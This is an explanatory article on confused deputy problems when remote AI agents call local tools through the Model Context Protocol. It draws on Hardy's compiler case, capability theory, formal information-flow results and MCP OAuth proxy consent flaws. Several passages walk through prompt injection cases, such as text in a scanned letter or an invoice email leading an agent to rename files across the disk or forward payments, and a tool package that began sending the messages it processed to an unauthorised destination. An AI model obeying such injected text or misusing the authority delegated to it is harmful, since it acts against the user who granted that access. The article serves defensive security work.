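# Confused deputy problems when trusted local tools relay requests from remote AI

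## The confused deputy and the path from a remote AI to a local tool

A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its own authority for a party who lacks that authority. The idea comes from computer security in the 1980s. The problem can occur without anyone breaking in or stealing a password. Every check passes because it applies to the deputy, which has permission.

A principal is any party that can hold authority or make a request, such as a person, a program, a website, or an AI agent. The original requester is the principal that started a chain of requests. The immediate caller is the program that hands a request to the next program, which often has no evidence about anyone earlier in the chain than the caller.

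The confused deputy problem has returned with AI assistants that act on people's own computers. The model is a remote agent, meaning it runs on a provider's servers and acts by calling tools. The tools are local software that runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions. A person's typed request passes through several programs before a file changes on disk, and little of the information that identifies the person reaches the last one.

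### The compiler at Tymshare

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the problem through "a nearly true story" set around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its operating system resembled Unix. The compiler, which turns source code into something the machine can run, was in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

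Hardy's group then had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the group gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own home directory.

SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the compiler's license and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing information. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, but the analysis is the same either way.

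Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in another directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but that name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with rightful access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when the group later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

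Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had both the license and the permissions of whoever ran it. Its programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use when it asked to open a file. Security researchers call both kinds of permission ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to whatever a program does without the program having to select it.

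An access control list, which is kept with a resource and names who may use it, does not solve this. It records which programs may write to a file, but not on whose behalf they are writing. Hardy left the proof as an exercise, with a hint that STAT needs protection too. Leaving the compiler off BILL's list could protect the billing records. But the compiler must be on STAT's list to do its job, so a user who names STAT as the debugging file still destroys the statistics.

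### Switching hats, and the capability

The engineers' first repair was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it selected the user's authority for debugging output, a request to write over BILL would fail, as it should.

This solved the immediate problem but generalised badly. Some Tymshare applications needed more than two authorities, and nobody saw an obvious way to extend the hats to the system's authority mechanisms that didn't involve files. The changes also spread through the system. Hardy saw a deeper fault too, which was that one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write and a separate one authorised it to write there, so the instruction and the authorisation might not match.

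Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, unforgeable references that each name a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. To write to either file, the compiler would have to use the matching capability, thereby specifying which authority it was using. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

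University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe this in Unix terms. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler as a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. A process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing numbers; it has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. If the user asks for BILL, the launcher fails to open it, and the compiler's wider powers are never used.

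Hardy reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists. This claim deserves some skepticism, since Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based system KeyKOS. He also noted in the same article that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. This remark is less self-serving and has held up well. AI tools on ordinary desktops are in roughly that position, because their operating systems still rely heavily on ambient authority.

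### One harmless request, hop by hop

MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in the American research organisation's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so the product itself appears to be the source. This definition suits a long chain of programs better than Hardy's account of authorities mixing inside one program, because it focuses on what each program passes on.

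One example is a chain built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call tools offered by separate servers. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that contains the AI, such as a desktop assistant. The server is the program that carries out tool calls, and despite its name it can run on the user's own machine. The client is the host's connection to exactly one server.

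A person opens a desktop assistant, points it at a folder of scanned letters, and types: rename the files in this folder.

**From the person to the model.** The host sends the sentence to the provider's servers, along with descriptions of the available tools. The provider can normally tie the request to a signed-in account, but the model receives a stretch of text containing the person's sentence and everything else the host included. Labels can mark which part came from the person, and developers train models to give such parts priority, but these labels are less reliable than a login. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

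**From the model to the host.** The model cannot access the folder directly. It produces a structured tool call that names an operation and its parameters, and an execution layer passes the call to whatever carries it out, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes. The result is added to the model's text, and the model proposes the next call. Renaming the files in a folder might take one call to list them, several to read them and several more to rename them. This sequence isn't fixed in advance. The model infers it from everything it has read, including retrieved documents and the output of earlier tools. The host can establish that a call came from the model, and in which conversation, but not which piece of text led to it.

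The host still has more information than any other program on the path because it keeps the full conversation, and MCP makes it responsible for consent. It can also ask the user to confirm a call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show a call's inputs before sending it. A user who reads "rename letter1 to 2019-03-bank" and clicks yes gives the host new evidence of what they want. However, the protocol does not require these steps, and it leaves the form of the interaction to each developer.

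The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two standard ways to carry a call from the host to the local server. In the local one, called the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over the server's standard input and output. This gives the server good grounds for treating the program that launched it as its immediate caller, but no information about the person using that program.

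The message contains the tool's name and arguments. It must also state the protocol version and the features the client supports, which MCP calls "capabilities" (unrelated to Hardy's use of the word). It should normally include the client's name and version. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the client's name as self-reported and unverified, and advises developers not to rely on it for security decisions. The protocol reserves no field for the person's identity or for a record that the person approved the call, though vendors may add their own fields.

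The server cannot fill the gap by reading the conversation, because MCP's design principles withhold it from servers. They do so for good reason, since a file-renaming tool should not read a user's medical questions, but this leaves the server with no independent way to check what the person asked for. The server cannot use an open connection to identify the conversation either. Since the July 2026 revision, a client may send unrelated requests over the same connection, and the Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers from treating the connection as a proxy for one conversation. So a rename request from the letters task and one from an unrelated task can arrive one after the other, alike in every field that matters.

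A Model Context Protocol server has even less information about its caller when it uses the network transport, *Streamable HTTP*. The server runs as an independent process that can accept many clients. It can still run on the user's own machine, but the transport does not guarantee that the caller is the host the user intended. The specification therefore requires the server to check the origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser request. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine, and that all servers authenticate their callers.

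If the person had typed the sentence on a web page, the path would need a bridge, which is software that carries requests from one setting to a more powerful one. A browser extension can serve as a bridge. The user grants the extension its permissions, often at installation, and they stay in force whichever page later prompts it to act. The desktop program that receives the message can check that it came from the extension. But the extension would have to establish whether the person, the page or some other script on the page started the request, and pass that information to the program.

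**From the server to the operating system.** The server asks the operating system to rename each file, which it identifies by name. The operating system checks which account the server is running under. This is normally the person's own account. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client that launched them. The folder's access control list includes the person, so the renaming succeeds. It would also succeed for any other file the person is allowed to change, in any folder.

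*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) describes the same problem for MCP in general. The systems behind a server authorise requests based only on the server's identity, without information about which agent made the call or why. As in the Tymshare case, the caller passes a name to a program whose ambient authority covers far more than the job requires.

For the letters none of this matters, since everyone on the path wants the same thing. But a request with a different origin would look the same at the last two hops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case. A user authorises an AI agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment or for data to be forwarded. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit on the original task. The final service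 receives a valid credential, authenticates its caller correctly and carries out the action, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the request.

The same paper lists three differences from the operating-system case. The decision to act depends on a prompt and is probabilistic, whereas Hardy's compiler followed fixed code. The authority is spread over people, operators, agents and services. And the adversary's request arrives as content inside a document or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call. The third difference probably weakens older defences the most, because a program that checks calls doesn't look for instructions in the text of an invoice.

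### Stolen credentials, malicious tools and prompt injection

Writers on AI security often run several problems together here. They can occur in one incident, but they call for different repairs.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes credential theft, in which an attacker takes a key and uses it elsewhere, from the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its legitimate authority toward someone else's goal. In a pure confused-deputy case, the key never leaves its rightful holder, so replacing it afterwards achieves nothing, and the logs record an authorised program taking authorised actions. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that an MCP server can reuse one caller's authorisation for another without any theft or any flaw in the systems behind the server.

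A malicious tool differs from a confused deputy because its maker, or whoever has taken it over, is the adversary. Hardy called the Trojan horse the "companion problem". A person who runs a program yields authority to it, and a dishonest program abuses that authority. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, the MCP package postmark-mcp, which had a clean history over fifteen releases until an update in 2025 began sending the messages it processed to an unauthorised destination. A malicious server can also confuse the model. By default, hosts add a server's responses to the model's input as trusted text, so false results from one server may lead the model to misuse its access to another.

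Prompt injection is text in a page, message or tool result that a model treats as an instruction. It is the usual way to turn a model into a confused deputy, and people often use the two terms interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. Injected text that makes a chatbot with no tools answer in rhyme doesn't use anyone's authority. Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy because it misused its authority, though no language model was involved.

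*Delegation Without Trust* blurs this line somewhat, since its definition of the confused deputy has injected content as the means of manipulation. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R.

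In the paper's example, an employee asks an AI agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee does not have permission to read the personnel database, but the agent does, and it shows the salaries. The employee asks openly, without using hidden text.

Under a literal reading of this definition, nothing is wrong with renaming the scanned letters, even when a stranger's text causes it, because the authenticated user owns the files and (user, target) is therefore in R. The condition holds only if the stranger takes the user's place in the formula, since the stranger had no right to rename the files. The formula is sound, but applying it requires knowing whom to put in it, and that information is lost along the path.

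### The model, the tool or both

It follows that no single program on the path is always the deputy.

The model is the confused deputy when a stranger's text leads it to use tools that the user gave it for another purpose. Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider the agent a confused deputy whenever it exercises its user's authority while acting on data from a less trusted party. The local server may have worked correctly, since it carried out a well-formed call from a legitimate client.

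The local tool is the deputy when it uses the person's permissions for a caller the person never authorised, such as another program on the same machine. A model need not be involved. If one is, it may have done what its own user asked, in which case improving its resistance to prompt injection would not help. Official Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance warns that other processes on a machine may be able to reach a local server, and recommends the stdio transport to limit access to just the MCP client.

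The model and the server can both act as confused deputies in the same incident. Suppose one of the scanned letters contains text that the model takes as an order to rename files elsewhere on the disk. The model misapplies the access it has for the letters. The server then misapplies the person's access to the whole disk, because the call it received did not include the job's restriction to one folder. The same thing happens in the invoice case, except that the missing restriction is the read-only limit.

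How far Hardy's repair applies depends on which program one is trying to fix. The server is ordinary code, like the compiler, and a developer can limit the authority it holds. If the user picks a folder and the server receives access to that folder alone, a request for any other file fails regardless of what text the model has processed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not provide this restriction by itself. Tools refer to things such as a shopping cart or an open browser window by handles, which are ordinary strings. For servers that authenticate their callers, the MCP guidance says that a handle "is a name, not a capability", so the server has to check the caller's right to it on every call.

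The model is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler, which used separate pieces of code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A model has only one body of text and one process that continues it. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. He advises putting the limits outside the model, in ordinary code that constrains what the system can do. That seems right but incomplete. In the letters example, such limits would keep a stranger's text from reaching the rest of the disk, but the text could still lead the model to choose bad names for the files in the folder, because the stranger's request and the person's request need the same permission.

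## What formal work shows about permission lists, capabilities and tracking of origin

Before anyone connected language models to desktops, researchers had proved that limiting which resources a program can reach does not stop outsiders from influencing what it writes to those resources. They asked what a program needs to know about a request to decide correctly whether to allow it, and which mechanisms supply that information.

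### Close's argument against access lists

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) claims that access control lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two principals interact, "since required information is not retained across message sends". HP Laboratories published the paper as a report after the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected it.

1. A service with an access list identifies the sender of a request and looks up whether that sender may use the resource the request names.
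2. Senders often name resources that they learned about from somebody else.
3. When a sender copies such a name into a new request, nothing in the request shows who supplied it.
4. The right decision can depend on who supplied the name, because that party may have no right to the resource.

Losing track of who originally made a request does no harm when there are only two principals, because the sender is the original requester. But with three principals, the service may have to decide whether to allow a request without knowing who originally made it.

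In a June post to a web-standards mailing list, Close (2009) worked through a case in which a photo site and a printing site both keep files with one storage service. To print a picture, the photo site asks the printing site to open a job. The printing site creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and sends back the file's address. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy the picture to that address. The service confirms that the photo site may read the picture and write to the file, then makes the copy.

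Suppose the printing site instead sends back the address of another of the user's photos. The photo site makes the same kind of request as before, and because it is allowed to change its own photos, the storage service overwrites one with the other. The printing site had no permission for that photo and never asked the storage service to change it.

Ian Hickson, then editor of the HTML standard, replied that the photo site had trusted hostile input. Close asked what input validation it should have done. The address was well formed and pointed to the service that both sites used. The photo site could presumably have compared it with a list of its own photos, but it would need a similar check for everything else it has permission to write. It would then be repeating the storage service's access decision without knowing what the printing site is entitled to. Such rules also tend to get longer.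 The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Close preferred web-keys, which are web addresses that contain an unguessable secret and so work as capabilities. The messages keep the same format, and the photo site needs no extra checks. The printing site can return only keys it holds, and nobody gave it one for the user's other photos.

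The argument holds for any service that knows only its immediate caller. A request could still carry more information, such as who supplied each name in it, but a service that used this information would be doing more than consulting an access list.

Close criticised a browser standard that gives a server the origin of the page that sent a request. The origin header that local MCP servers check has the same limit, since it does not show where a permitted caller got the file names it sends.

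### The case for capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls it a myth that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent, because they differ in how programs refer to files and how permissions change over time. The two look equivalent in a table that omits those differences. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and cells stating what that user or program may do with that file. Each column is an access control list, and each row is a list of capabilities.

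An access list refers to users, so a program needs a separate way to name the file, normally a filename, which gives no permission. A capability both names the file and gives permission to use it.

Miller and colleagues use the term *no designation without authority* for the property that designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it. They argue that no access-list system can have this property. It prevents one party's name for a file from being combined with another party's permission to use it, which is how Hardy's compiler came to overwrite the billing records.

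A related property is *no ambient authority*, which requires a program to select the authority it is using. Unix file permissions lack this property, and Miller and colleagues compare them to a door that opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. If the door needs a key instead, a program can keep track of what each key is for and use it only for that.

Using capabilities does not by itself prevent confused deputy problems. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works is about as exposed as a program that cannot choose which authority to use. "No designation without authority" is a stronger property than requiring a program to select the authority it uses, and it implies that requirement. Every request has to designate a resource, so if the designation carries the authority, the requester selects an authority by making the request.

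On this basis, Miller and colleagues rated ordinary Unix and Windows NT file permissions "danger" for confused deputies. They rated a scheme of signed certificates "better" because a program must choose which certificate to present, though it can still name a resource without having a certificate for it. Unix file descriptors and object capabilities, in which a reference to an object is itself the permission to use it, were rated "best".

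Their claim was narrower than some later summaries of it. They wrote that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. They said only that one common type of problem, in which a malicious party designates a resource it should not be able to access, "simply cannot occur". A malicious party can also do harm without designating anything.

### A definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks

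Miller and colleagues made their argument in prose. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed was the first formal definition of when a program is free from confused deputy attacks. They tested capabilities against that definition.

They used a very small programming language. A program is a sequence of commands, each running in a region that has the authority of one principal. The principals are ordered by authority, from ⊥ at the bottom to ⊤ at the top. Memory consists of locations, and O(r) is the principal that owns location r. Code in a region with authority P may write to r only if

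P ≥ O(r).

The code must also hold a write reference to r, which may be part of its own text or come from memory.

The language can run under two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks authority when code writes. Under the capability rules, it checks earlier, whenever code obtains a value, and halts the program if that value is a write reference the region has no right to use. Code therefore never holds a reference it is not allowed to use, which is how Rajani and colleagues express the principle of "no designation without authority". They compare this with Firefox, which intercepts objects passing from one website's code to another's.

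By Theorem 1, the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow. They also allow some steps that the capability rules forbid, because under access control a program may store a reference that it could never use itself.

To define an attack, the paper leaves a gap in the program for an adversary's commands. Let E be the program with the gap, E[c] the program with commands c in it, A the adversary's region, and H the contents of memory at the start. An arrow →* stands for a run that finishes. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for all commands c with

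⟨H, E[c]⟩ →* H′

and for every location r that the adversary would like to change, at least one of these clauses holds:

1. **No adversary control.** For all commands c′, if ⟨H, E[c′]⟩ →* H″, then H″(r) = H′(r).
2. **Direct adversary write.** There are commands c″ such that ⟨H, A{c″}⟩ →* H‴ and H‴(r) = H′(r).

In words, either nothing the adversary does affects the final value of r, or the adversary could have put that value there without a deputy. Different locations may satisfy different clauses.

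The definition depends only on final values, so it applies to any mechanism, but it covers only writes. Any code in this language may read through any read reference it holds, so the definition does not cover a deputy that reveals secrets. It also does not cover runs that never finish, so a mechanism that halts the program during an attack passes, whatever else the halt disrupts.

### The attack that capabilities stop

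The compiler case, without its billing file for now, looks like this:

⊥{ • } ∘ ⊤{ (!rO) := compile(!rS) }

The dot marks the gap for the adversary, who is the compiler's caller and has the lowest authority. The compiler runs afterwards with the highest authority. An exclamation mark means "the contents of". The compiler reads the source program from rS, reads a reference to the output file from rO, and writes the compiled program to that file.

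Suppose the caller puts a write reference to a protected location r into rO. Under the access-control rules, the run finishes because the compiler has permission to write to r. Clause 1 fails because a different source program would have left a different result in r. Clause 2 also fails, unless r already held that result, because the caller cannot write to r directly.

Under the capability rules, the attack fails before the compiler runs. The caller must obtain the reference before storing it in rO, and the system halts any code that obtains a write reference it has no right to use. The caller can therefore pass on only references to locations it could have written itself, so clause 2 holds for all of them. This confirms Miller and colleagues' argument for the type of attack they described.

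### Three attacks that capabilities do not stop

In the compiler case, the adversary supplies the reference. Rajani and colleagues then give three cases in which the deputy already has it.

**The value attack.** The deputy copies the contents of r′, which the adversary can write, into r, which the adversary cannot:

⊤{ r := !r′ }

Whether the adversary puts 41 or 42 in r′, the same number ends up in r, so clause 1 fails. Clause 2 also fails, because the adversary cannot write to r directly. This breaks no capability rule, since the adversary handled only a number and the deputy used a reference it was entitled to use. The paper compares this to a web server that passes a visitor's text into a protected database.

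**Implicit influence.** The adversary supplies neither the location nor the value:

⊤{ if !rA then rH := 41 else rH := 42 }

The deputy writes one of two numbers that its programmer chose, but the adversary can write to rA and so decides which one. Both clauses fail for rH. A local tool has the same structure if one word in a web page determines whether it deletes or keeps a file.

**The initial heap attack.** The heap is the program's memory. Here the deputy writes the contents of one location to wherever another location points:

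⊤{ (!rA) := !r′A }

The adversary can write to both rA and r′A. Before the program starts, rA already contains a write reference to a protected location rH. Under the capability rules, the adversary cannot obtain that reference, but does not need it. If the adversary leaves rA alone and puts a number in r′A, the deputy follows the existing reference and writes the number to rH.

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which capabilities prevent every attack. A location is protected if the adversary cannot write to it. If the adversary would like to change a protected location, no deputy's code may contain a write reference to it, and memory may not contain one at the start. A deputy could get such a reference only from its own code, from memory or from the adversary. The assumptions rule out the first two sources, and the capability rules rule out the third. These locations therefore never change,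 so clause 1 holds for all of them.

This is close to saying that a deputy is safe if it can't access anything worth attacking. Hardy's compiler would fail the test because it needs a reference to its statistics file. Rajani and colleagues concede that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Capability researchers have since described a similar limit. In *Confused deputy*, a July 2026 mailing list post, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems cannot contain confused deputy vulnerabilities. William Leslie replied that they can, because a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose one. The client can then name a resource without having authority over it. A local tool that keeps a table of open files and lets clients select them by short text labels could have this vulnerability.

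Mark Miller, the 2003 paper's first author, answered that its argument was precise but not formal. Roughly, a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources. Miller called this a "severe restriction" and said that many normal deputies do not meet it, though most of those are not vulnerable.

But Miller's condition is weaker than Theorem 4's, because it lets a deputy hold powerful references as long as nobody selects among them by name. The deputy in the value attack meets Miller's condition and still writes the adversary's number to a protected location. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a confused deputy. Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, had started a discussion that March in which Karp gave this definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." By that definition, none of the three attacks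 involves a confused deputy, because the adversary never designates the resource.

Karp's definition helps identify what capabilities fix, but the broader definition is more useful to the owner of the protected location. An outsider chose the location's contents, and replacing the tool's filenames with capabilities would not have prevented that.

### Tracking where values came from

Rajani and colleagues' alternative starts from the access-control rules and adds provenance, by giving every value a label that records whose memory contributed to it. A constant in the program's text gets the label ⊤. When code reads location r through a reference with label ℓ, the result gets the label

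ℓ ⊓ O(r),

where ⊓ means the greatest lower bound, the highest authority that is no higher than either one. A value that has passed through the adversary's memory therefore carries a low label wherever it goes next. Before a write to r, the system checks that

ℓ_reference ⊓ ℓ_value ≥ O(r).

Both the choice of location and the value must come from sources with at least the authority of the location's owner. This rule stops the compiler from overwriting a protected file, since the reference to that file came from the caller's memory, but still lets it write to a file the caller owns.

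The paper calls this version explicit-only tracking because it follows copied values but not the effect of branches. The outcomes for the four attacks are:

| Attack | What the adversary controls | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit-only tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The location and the value | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Value | The value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
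| Implicit influence | Which of two fixed values | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Initial heap | The value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

Explicit-only tracking misses implicit influence because 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's own code, so both carry the label ⊤. The adversary's bit is gone by the time of the write.

Theorem 5 guarantees that explicit-only tracking prevents every attack under somewhat weaker assumptions than Theorem 4. A deputy's code still must not contain references to protected locations that the adversary would like to change. Memory may contain such references, but only in places the adversary can write, because anything the deputy reads from there gets a low label. The theorem therefore covers the initial heap case. It still doesn't cover the value attack, because the deputy's code contains the reference, although the label check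 happens to stop that attack.

Full tracking adds a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch or loop, the system lowers this label, written pc, to reflect whoever influenced the condition, and it restores the old label on the way out. The check before a write becomes

ℓ_reference ⊓ ℓ_value ⊓ pc ≥ O(r).

In the implicit influence case, the condition came from the adversary's memory, so pc is low inside the branch and the system stops both writes. By Theorem 6, full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in this language, whatever the code or initial memory. The only exception is code that the programmer has deliberately exempted.

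One drawback is the extra computation needed to maintain labels for values and for every nested branch. Rajani and colleagues say that explicit-only tracking can run far more efficiently, but they report no measurements.

Full tracking also stops harmless programs. If a program's author has it write 41 or 42 to a location depending on a setting with a less trusted owner, full tracking halts the program even when no adversary is present. Explicit-only tracking lets that program run but still halts a plain copy from a less trusted location to a more trusted one. The labels record who could have influenced a value, but they don't show whether anyone hostile did.

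Some of this excess follows from the proof. Full tracking enforces a stronger property, information flow integrity, under which less trusted data may not affect more trusted data. Theorem 7 shows that this property implies freedom from confused deputy attacks. The converse does not hold, because a program with no gap for an adversary can still violate integrity by copying data.

### Why deputies need endorsement

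The two-clause definition has a problem with ordinary service programs, which exist to let less privileged people affect things they cannot change directly. The full compiler case includes a further command that works out a charge from the source program and writes it to the billing location rB:

endorsed ⊤{ rB := billing(!rS) }

Without the word "endorsed", this correct behaviour would count as an attack. A different source program produces a different charge, so clause 1 fails. The caller cannot write to the billing file, so clause 2 fails too.

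Programmers use endorsement to mark a region of code that is meant to act on someone else's behalf. The revised definition splits the program at its endorsed regions and requires each remaining stretch to satisfy the original clauses. The compiler still fails the definition, as it should, because the stretch with the caller and the output command contains the original attack, but the billing command no longer contributes to the failure.

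The proofs assume that the programmer's endorsement is correct. Inside an endorsed region, the tracking rules skip the label check and apply only the ordinary check on the region's authority. If the billing function had an error that let an odd source file produce a charge of zero, none of the theorems would rule it out. Full tracking with endorsement therefore prevents every attack except those that pass through code the programmer has endorsed.

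### A deputy that copies an outsider's value

Suppose a local tool holds a reference to one file, a person's address book. The person asks an assistant to copy a phone number from a scanned letter into the address book. The letter's sender has no access to that file.

Access control permits the write, and so do capabilities, because the person gave the tool that reference for this purpose. But neither clause of the definition holds, because changing the number in the letter would change the number in the address book, and the sender could not have written it there directly. Formally, this is the value attack, and explicit-only tracking would stop it because the number carries the sender's label.

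But the person asked for exactly this. An honest sender and one who gives a false number produce the same labels and the same sequence of operations. To make the tool usable, its developer has to endorse the copying step. That step could check that the value looks like a phone number, or show it to the person before saving it. The label doesn't distinguish a right number from a wrong one, or record that the person wanted the sender's letter to have this influence.

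Tracking still reduces the developer's work, because the step that needs trust is short enough to inspect and can be limited to a single field. Full tracking would halt the write if text from the letter influenced the choice of file anywhere outside that step.

A language model makes such a step hard to isolate. If the model reads the letter and then proposes the whole tool call, every part of the call may depend on the letter, including the choice of file. Strict tracking would therefore give the entire call the sender's label. Endorsing the model's output would avoid this, but it would also exempt everything the model does from tracking. Designers of systems that label data for AI agents have to get around this dilemma.

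### The condition for language-model agents

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines a confused deputy as a case where the authenticated user has no right to the target but the agent does. This definition does not use influence. It covers reading as well as writing, so it includes the employee's request for salaries, which falls outside the 2016 definition.

Whether the four attacks meet the condition depends on who the user is. If the adversary is the authenticated user, all four meet it, because the deputy has a right to the protected location and the adversary does not. If the adversary is an outsider whose text reaches an agent working for the owner of the files, as with the scanned letters, none of the four meets it, not even the compiler attack, which capabilities stop.

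If the adversary is the user, the condition also covers cases that are not attacks. The compiler's caller has no right to the billing file, but the compiler does and writes to it, so every correctly billed job would meet the condition. The condition has no counterpart to endorsement. In the March discussion that Miller started, Karp made the related point that the code updating the compiler's log acts for the compiler, not the requester. Karp also objected to having deputies check their requesters' permissions, because in many settings a deputy would violate policy or even the law by knowing those permissions, as with American medical privacy rules.

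The framework treats text from outsiders separately, as indirect prompt injection. An action counts as injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. Saving the phone number serves the task, so saving a false number would not count as injection.

One of the paper's examples has the same difficulty. A cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it finds an instruction on a recipe site to use a particular payment card. The paper calls this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. But its formula for source authorization accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would accept this one.

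A further requirement in the framework, data isolation, comes closer to Rajani and colleagues' solution. For each source s of the data in a tool call and each destination s′, it requires

(s, s′) ∈ R,

where R is the framework's set of permitted pairs.

The paper uses this mainly to prevent leaks between users. Taken literally, it would also stop the recipe site from choosing the card, unless R let the site influence payments, and it would stop a letter from changing the address book. Adding a permission for letters would make the address-book tool usable again but would let through false numbers along with correct ones. The check also depends on knowing where each argument came from after a model has processed it, which according to the paper "requires solving information flow tracking for neural networks".

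## MCP proxy servers: consent and tokens given to one party and used by another

The recipe site and the scanned letter are hard cases because a language model has mixed an outsider's text with the user's. MCP's security guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for a simpler problem, in which a person lets one program use an account and a server then applies that consent to a different program. This can happen with no model involved.

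MCP bases its authorization rules on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person signs in at an authorization server, which shows a consent page. If the person agrees, the server sends a code to the program's redirect address. The program exchanges the code for an access token, which it then sends with each request. The authorization server identifies each program by its client ID. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client is the program that asks for the token, and the MCP server is the service that accepts it.

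### One client ID for everybody

According to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, most MCP servers are in practice proxies in front of a service that already has its own authorization server. That authorization server may not let unknown programs register, so the proxy registers once and presents the same client ID for every MCP client. The proxy also acts as an authorization server for the MCP clients and gives each one a separate ID.

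Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists four conditions that together let one client benefit from consent meant for another:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service.
- New MCP clients can register with the proxy automatically.
- The outside service leaves a cookie in the person's browser after the first approval, and skips its consent page when it finds that cookie again.
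- The proxy does not ask the person about each new client before sending the browser to the outside service.

Suppose a person has approved access for a desktop assistant. Later, a client that a stranger registered triggers a new authorization request in the same browser.

| Party | Evidence it has | Conclusion it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A memory of approving the desktop assistant | None, since no new consent page appears |
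| The outside service | A cookie from an earlier approval of the proxy's client ID | The person consents to this request too |
| The proxy | A valid code from the outside service for this person | The person has approved the new client |

The proxy then issues a code to the stranger's client, which can exchange it for a token and use the outside service as the user. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls such codes stolen, although the proxy itself issues them to the client.

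Skipping a repeated consent page is sensible when a client ID stands for one application. Here it stands for any number of applications, and the request does not show this. This is Close's problem with three principals again, because the outside service correctly identifies the proxy as its immediate caller but cannot determine which client the proxy is acting for. The case also fits the formula from the last section if the new client takes the user's place, because the proxy has a right to the account and the client does not.

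### Separate consent for each client

Only the proxy can tell the MCP clients apart, so the fix has to be made there. The guidance requires the proxy to record which client IDs each user has approved and to check that record before starting an authorization with the outside service. A cookie that records the user's consent has to be tied to a particular client.

If the client is new, the proxy must show its own consent page that names the client, lists the permissions it wants at the outside service, and shows the redirect address where the proxy will send the result. Cloudflare's sample page asks whether to allow the named client to access the account, and states which host will receive the access. The host is useful to a careful reader because the client's owner can give it a familiar name, but must have the result sent somewhere they can collect it.

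The proxy links the browser to an approval with a random value, which it must store only after the person has agreed. If it stores the value earlier, the consent page has no effect, because the later check will succeed even if the person never agreed. When the outside service sends the browser back, the proxy must compare the returned value with the stored one, then delete the stored one so that nobody can use it twice.

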